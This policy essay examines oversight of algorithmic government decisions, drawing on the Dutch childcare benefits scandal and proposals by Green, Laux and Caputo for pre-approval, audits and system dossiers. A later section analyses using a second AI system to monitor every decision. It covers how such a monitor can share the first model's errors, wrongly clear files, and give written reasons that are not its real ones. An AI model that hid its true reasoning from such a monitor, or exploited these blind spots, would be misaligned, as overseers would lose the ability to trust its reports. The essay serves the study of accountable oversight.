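The House set up its first inquiry in July 2020 and asked for a report by Christmas. The committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for less than two weeks that November. It concluded that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", that the cabinet, parliament, the tax office and the courts all shared responsibility, and that ministers had missed the scale of the problem despite repeated warnings. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

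The committee's remit excluded the role of the House and risk profiles that used nationality, although it could mention the House where members had played a prominent part. In February 2021 a majority supported a fuller inquiry. Renske Leijten, who had sat on the first committee and whose party had proposed the fuller inquiry, told DutchNews.nl that parliament still did not know what part nationality had played in risk profiling.

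The second committee started work in February 2022 and held 40 public hearings in the autumn of 2023. Witnesses had to appear and could be prosecuted for lying. Its conclusions, published in English in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), were harsher about parliament. The House had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and, encouraged by journalists, pushed for a tougher fraud policy. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again because the underlying patterns remained.

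### Why parliament acted so late

The tax office chose its strict approach after 2009, but the House did not force it to suspend collection until November 2019. One reason is that ministers gave the House information that was incomplete, wrong or late. In May 2020 the junior finance ministers corrected a progress report they had sent 13 days earlier (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën, 2020). Two years later the government corrected its account of how widely staff had used the risk scores. A parliament that relies on ministries for information may find out about a problem only when journalists or victims reveal it.

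Poor information only partly excuses the House, because members knew enough to ask how large the repayments were and what the parents had done wrong. Weekers wrote to the House in 2013 that tougher checks could affect law-abiding people, and in September 2014 the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, mentioned the large repayments in a discussion with members.

A shortage of expert staff made it harder to ask detailed questions. The second committee thanked 24 staff members by name and consulted outside academics, and still needed two years. An ordinary member preparing for a debate has only a tiny fraction of that support. The committee recommended strengthening support for members and ensuring that the House has the right information. It also wanted a larger budget for the data protection authority. This would help parliament indirectly, because members can use the authority's findings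 without examining a model themselves.

Party loyalty is another obstacle. A Dutch cabinet normally depends on a majority in the House, so members of the governing parties who expose a scandal damage their own ministers. Some do it anyway. Pieter Omtzigt, who belonged to a governing party, pursued the childcare case for years with Leijten from the opposition, but a system of oversight should not depend on finding members like him.

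The Dutch parliament also had to judge laws it had passed itself. It had left out the hardship clause, approved heavier penalties for benefit mistakes despite criticism from the Council of State, and passed the law that allowed SyRI. Australia gave its Robodebt inquiry to a former judge, who had not voted on the laws involved. The second Dutch committee shows that members can criticise their own institution severely, but the first inquiry had largely left out parliament's role. Five of the second committee's eight members lost their places after the November 2023 election, before it finished its report.

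Members might have noticed the problem much earlier if the law had required the benefits department to publish every year how many benefits it had reduced to zero, how much it had demanded back, and how much the affected parents had failed to pay. Members would have needed no technical explanation to understand a table showing thousands of demands for more than €10,000 over missing payments of less than €100. The department could have produced this table without disclosing anything about the risk model.

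## Proposals to replace case-by-case review

Several legal scholars doubt that caseworkers can catch an AI system's mistakes one decision at a time, so they want to supervise AI mainly through evidence about many decisions at once. They propose requiring evidence before an office starts using a system, auditing the system afterwards, or having a second AI system check the first.

### Approval before use

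Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. None requires an agency to test its staff's ability to oversee an algorithm before adopting it. Most research suggests that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, so Green thinks the policies help agencies justify using bad systems.

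He cites a case in Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Under Green's alternative, an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and he gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

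| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or fully automated | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it passes open and rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for its task, with stricter standards where mistakes do more harm. A benefits office could let a reliable program calculate a payment from income and rent, but it would need a person to judge whether an applicant had a good reason for missing her rent.

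Where people and an algorithm work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, because those are quick to run, and then with the staff who would use the system. Suppose caseworkers get 8% of claims wrong without a fraud score, and the agency hopes the score will cut this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 2,550 decisions from caseworkers with the score and 2,550 from caseworkers without it. At 12 minutes per file, the experiment would take about 1,020 hours, or half a year of one caseworker's time, which is little for a program that will score hundreds of thousands of people.

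In the second stage, the agency would publish its report and wait for democratic approval. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve departments' surveillance technology after a public meeting. National agencies could publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies do for new regulations. In 2023 the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights also favoured prevention and warned states against relying on "test and remedy" approaches.

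The experiment relies on people agreeing about which claims were wrong. Johann Laux of the University of Oxford, who largely supports Green's approach, points out that agreement is harder to reach when the aim is to protect fundamental rights, because people disagree about what a good outcome is. A report full of test results could then look more conclusive than it is.

Elected members may also approve harmful systems. The Dutch parliament passed the law that allowed SyRI and pushed for a tougher fraud policy, so a vote might not have protected the parents. Green could reply that members would at least have had to vote on published evidence, and that agency leaders could not easily blame caseworkers for a system the leaders had defended. But a majority can vote for a program whose mistakes fall on a minority, so courts would need the power to overrule that vote.

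Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism applies to a caseworker who looks at a score before she signs a refusal. It does not extend to an appeal, where the applicant can bring receipts that neither the program nor the caseworker had.

### Institutions that distrust their own overseers

Laux goes further than Green by designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail too. Some lack the skill to judge a system. Others have a reason to ignore problems, such as an auditor who hopes the developer will hire her again. Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory, which holds that people have good reason to trust a democracy because it doesn't depend on trusting its officials, who have limited terms and powers and answer to courts.

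He applies six principles of this kind to AI. Overseers should have to justify their role with evidence of competence, hold it for a limited time, decide in groups, have limited powers, answer to courts and work openly.

Group decisions can reduce errors. The caseworker in the earlier example corrected 30% of wrong outputs but wrongly changed 2% of right ones, so 1,000 outputs with 50 errors ended up with 54. Suppose three such caseworkers review every file separately, and the office changes an output only if at least two of them want to. They would correct fewer of the wrong outputs, 21.6%, but would wrongly change only 0.12% of the right ones, because two people would have to make the same rare mistake. About 40 errors would remain. However, the office would need three times as many reviewers, and their mistakes would have to be independent, which is unlikely if all three are looking at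 the same score of 0.83.

The principles can also conflict. Replacing auditors every few years makes it harder for a developer to win them over, but new auditors need time to learn how to test a model. Laux would therefore combine rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Institutional design matters partly because telling reviewers about their biases does not remove the causes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the EU's law for focusing on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to address automation bias caused by design and context.

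A sceptic could answer that the Netherlands already had several layers of overseers. They relied on the same wrong information from the tax office, so another body reading the same letters would not have helped. Distrust is useful only if overseers also question the information they are given, as inspectors did when they visited the tax office in person.

### Reasons for a program instead of reasons for a decision

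American law may already accept systems that nobody can follow step by step. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argues that an agency can meet legal transparency requirements by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. For example, a benefits agency would explain that its model predicts which claims are fraudulent, describe how it trained the model, and show how often the predictions were right on claims not used in training. It would not have to explain how the model's 500 decision trees produced a score of 0.83 for a particular claim.

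Medicine offers some support for this position. Doctors prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they help. If a validated program makes half as many mistakes as unaided caseworkers, an agency that rejects it because it is hard to explain will wrongly refuse more people.

Evidence that a program seldom errs can justify the agency's choice of program, but a refused applicant wants to know whether the agency was right about her. American constitutional law gives some weight to both. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, the procedure a person is owed depends on the stakes and the risk of a wrongful decision. Such evidence is therefore relevant, but it does not remove her right to contest the refusal. The Houston teachers' main obstacle was secrecy, so their case does not show that a disclosed and validated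 model would have failed.

In practice, agencies may not disclose even basic information. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Bloch-Wehba (2021) argues that freedom of information laws have a limited capacity to hold algorithmic government to account, partly because private companies do much of the work and agencies disclose information only when somebody asks. Bloch-Wehba calls for transparency duties that apply directly to the companies, and for community control instead of supervision by a technical elite. The criticism of elite supervision applies equally to a newer plan that relies heavily on expert auditors.

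### A dossier for every system

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) starts from a dilemma that Caputo traces to the American railway regulators of the 1880s. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts are doing. Courts came to check mainly whether an agency had followed the right procedure, and agencies produced more and more paperwork to satisfy them. Changing one number in an air pollution standard recently took three years and 700,000 public comments.

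Caputo thinks AI could make government cheaper to understand and check. Federal agencies have already reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. He would require an agency to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that it relies on to make rules or decide cases. For a program that scores benefit claims, the dossier would contain roughly the following:

| Part | What the agency would record |
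|---|---|
| Role | Whether the program or a caseworker decides, and whether caseworkers use their discretion in practice |
| Data | Which past claims trained the model, and what is missing from them |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups |
| Stress tests | Attempts to make the program fail, and what the agency did about the results |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice falling accuracy, and when it will step in |
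| Explanations | What staff can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable this is |
| Change log | Each retraining or change of data, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who may change it |
| Supplier | The agency's right to audit the program, and any limits due to trade secrecy |

The dossier would become part of the official record that courts review. A refused applicant could argue, for example, that the agency never tested the program on people like her. But Caputo accepts that the reasons for an advanced model's decision may lie in patterns that nobody can yet interpret, and he asks agencies only to document which explanations they can offer and how far to trust them. A model that exceeded the Commissioner's 2019 limit on complexity could therefore still have a good dossier.

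Updates need their own rule, because an agency can change whom it refuses by retraining a model, without amending the regulation. Caputo would require the agency to revise its dossier, give public notice and explain the likely effects whenever an update is "material". To decide this, the agency would ask whether the update affects the number of refusals, the facts that drive the results, particular groups of people, or the basic type of model. If the update in effect changed the standard applicants had to meet, the agency would have to follow the procedure for amending a regulation.

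Comparing only totals would miss some material changes. Suppose the old and new versions of a program each refuse a benefit to 4,000 of the same 100,000 applicants, but only 2,500 people are refused by both. The refusal rate stays at 4%, yet the new version refuses 1,500 people the old one approved and approves 1,500 the old one refused. The agency can discover this by running both versions on the same files.

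An agency could also evade the rule by making a large change in small steps. If an update is material when it moves the refusal rate by at least one percentage point, five updates of 0.9 points each could raise the rate from 4% to 8.5% without notice. To prevent this, the agency should have to compare each update with the last version that went through the procedure, rather than with the previous version.

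### Judges who defer to an audit

Under what Caputo calls "deference to audit", courts would review the audit instead of examining the model themselves. If an agency had completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had an independent party confirm that it met the standards, judges would presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable. An applicant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but a general argument that AI is untrustworthy would not be enough.

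This arrangement suits judges, who know more about procedure than about statistics. But it also encourages agencies to get good at passing audits, which does not ensure good decisions. Caputo himself complains that agencies write defensively for the courts, and they could write the dossier the same way. The applicant would also have to find the flaw, although she has less money and expertise than anyone else involved. Caputo answers that the dossier would give her evidence she does not have now.

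Caputo would combine audit units inside the agencies, external auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and a central reviewer for high-impact systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. An audit unit inside an agency is not independent of it. The central reviewer may not be either. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court removed the protection that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of most independent agencies, so a White House reviewer and the agency under review would answer to the same president. For a program that refuses people benefits, the presumption in the agency's favour should depend on an audit by someone who does not answer to the president.

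Caputo acknowledges that his plan works only if the effort of checking AI systems grows more slowly than their complexity, and that otherwise the dossier would just add paperwork. Reading a model's internals may well fail this test, but rechecking its decisions should pass, because rechecking a housing benefit claim takes about as long whether a points table or a language model made the original decision.

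### What a statistical audit can show

Suppose auditors pick 1,000 of a program's 100,000 decisions at random. Experienced caseworkers decide the claims again without seeing the score or the original decision, and find 20 errors. The estimated error rate is 2%. Another random sample might have contained 15 errors or 26, so the auditors calculate a margin that allows for chance. At the usual 95% level it is

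$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} \approx 0.0087$$

or about 0.9 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.1% and 2.9%, which means somewhere between 1,100 and 2,900 wrong decisions. At 12 minutes per claim, the recheck takes 200 hours. To halve the margin, the auditors would need four times as many claims.

If the legal limit is 3%, the program passes with this result, though not by much. If the agency then updates the model and a second sample of 1,000 contains 35 errors, the program has probably got worse, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 25. The regulator can then order a correction that improves every later decision. As Caputo points out, overturning one decision by a biased caseworker does much less, because it may not change how that person decides the next case.

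An overall error rate can still mislead. Suppose the first sample consisted of 900 approvals and 100 refusals, with ten errors in each group. The error rate would be 1.1% for approvals but 10% for refusals. With only 100 refusals in the sample, the margin of error on their rate is almost six percentage points, so the auditors should deliberately draw more of them. The Commissioner's 2023 follow-up asked authorities to publish the expected number of false positives and false negatives separately. In a fraud program, false positives are honest people it flags, and false negatives are fraudsters it misses.

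A refused applicant who reads the audit learns that about one refusal in ten is wrong, but not whether hers is, unless her file was among the 1,000. The result gives her a good reason to appeal, though she still needs somebody to look at her rent receipts.

A low error rate also does not establish that a decision was lawful. If the program marked an applicant down for her nationality, but her income was also slightly too high for the benefit, the auditors would count the refusal as correct even though the office had discriminated against her. Auditors need separate tests for discrimination to find such cases.

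Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, which uses data on many outputs to prevent future harm. A statistical audit is systemic oversight, so it can lead to fixes in next year's program, but it does not get money in time to people whom the current program wrongly refused.

### AI that checks every decision

Even a large audit leaves 99,000 of the 100,000 decisions unexamined. Caputo suggests that a second AI system could check them all, because running another copy of a model costs little. It could flag cases for people to look at, compare similar claims with different outcomes and detect when results start to drift. In most of these cases the alternative is no review at all, so he is not proposing to take work away from human reviewers.

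Using an AI overseer to choose which files caseworkers check could uncover many more errors in the same time. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions are wrong, and the overseer flags 70% of the wrong ones and 3% of the right ones. It would flag 1,400 real errors and raise 2,940 false alarms. Caseworkers would need 868 hours to check all 4,340 flagged files, and almost a third of those files would contain an error. If they spent the same time on files chosen at random, those files would contain about 87 errors.

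But the second system may make the same errors it is meant to catch. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and an office might even use the same model for both jobs. Suppose half of the 2,000 errors arise because both systems misread the same kind of foreign rental contract. The overseer would miss all 1,000 of those and flag 70% of the rest, so it would find 700 errors and miss 1,300. Most of the missed errors would affect immigrants, while the office could truthfully say that an AI system had checked every decision.

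The best protection is to have people keep checking random files, including files that the overseer has cleared. In this example, 1,000 cleared files would contain about 13 errors. If most of them involved foreign contracts, the caseworkers would have found that the overseer tends to miss errors in those files. Using a different kind of model as the overseer would also help, as would planting known errors to see whether it catches them, although planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

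The overseer may also be as opaque as the system it checks. This matters more when it clears a file than when it flags one. A caseworker can look at the receipts in a flagged file and decide for herself, but nobody may ever look at a cleared file again. Any reasons the overseer writes out may not be the real ones, as Young's experiment with hints showed. Caputo would check its citations against the file and test whether the factors it mentions change the result. He hopes researchers will eventually be able to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, but he describes current techniques as limited and accepts that AI oversight may add errors and biases.

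He is also right that a caseworker's mind is opaque too. Psychologists have found that people often can't say accurately what influenced their judgement. But offices can hold a caseworker responsible for a decision. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that government has a "non-delegable core", in which somebody must remain accountable however capable the technology becomes. This argument is about responsibility, so a more accurate overseer would not answer it. Naming an official who is responsible for the overseer would partly answer it, provided that the official has the time and power to act on what the overseer misses.

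Caputo would likewise leave contested value judgments to people. The office's choice of 0.8 as its threshold is one such judgment. With a lower threshold, the office would catch more fraud but also refuse more honest applicants, and computation cannot determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one fraud.

Dependence is harder to guard against because it develops slowly. Caseworkers who know that a second system will check their work have less reason to be careful. If they see only flagged files, they get little practice with ordinary ones, and after a few years the office may no longer have anyone who can tell whether the second system works well. The system's supplier could then raise the price or refuse an audit. Caputo wants contracts to guarantee audit rights and let agencies switch suppliers, and wants the most important systems to be developed publicly.

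An office could also reserve a small share of claims, say 2%, for caseworkers to decide without AI. With 100,000 claims a year, that would be 2,000 claims and about 400 hours of work. The staff would keep their skills, and the office could regularly compare their decisions with the program's.

### The comparison with cars

Mijatović argued in 2023 that "we do not all have to understand" AI in detail to protect human rights from it. People who are not engineers follow traffic rules and understand that cars have to meet production standards, she wrote, and people who are not economists can agree on how to regulate financial markets. Her analogy seems to support the scholars who prefer tests to explanations.

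Car regulation relies heavily on testing. Authorities crash cars into barriers, set limits for braking distances and order recalls when a part keeps failing. Drivers don't need to understand the theory behind any of this. Some new cars use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, and regulators can test how often these cars brake in time without tracing the networks' weights. If this is acceptable when lives are at stake, a rule that excludes every model too complex for a person to follow looks too strict.

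However, the analogy is about what everybody needs to understand, not whether anybody can check, which is the concern behind the 2019 limit. An engineer can usually take failed brakes apart and find the cause, but no expert can do the same for a score that depends on millions of weights. Finance is a less reassuring example because, before the 2008 crisis, many banks and regulators misjudged securities that few of them understood.

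Mistakes are also easier to notice on the road. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, so regulators find out about a dangerous model even if they never understood its design. A wrong refusal of benefits looks like a correct one until somebody checks the claim. A public office must also have a lawful reason for each refusal, whereas a carmaker doesn't have to justify each journey to the driver. Mijatović made this last point herself in the sentence after the analogy.

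The comparison with cars therefore weakens the strict reading of the 2019 rule, but only for some uses. If a language model summarizes rent receipts and a caseworker can check the summaries against the originals, testing the model and correcting individual mistakes is a reasonable way to supervise it, much as it is for a car. But if the office refuses an applicant because a model predicts that she will commit fraud, there is no original to check the prediction against. Even if the office tests the model on 100,000 other people, it still has no reason to give her for the refusal.
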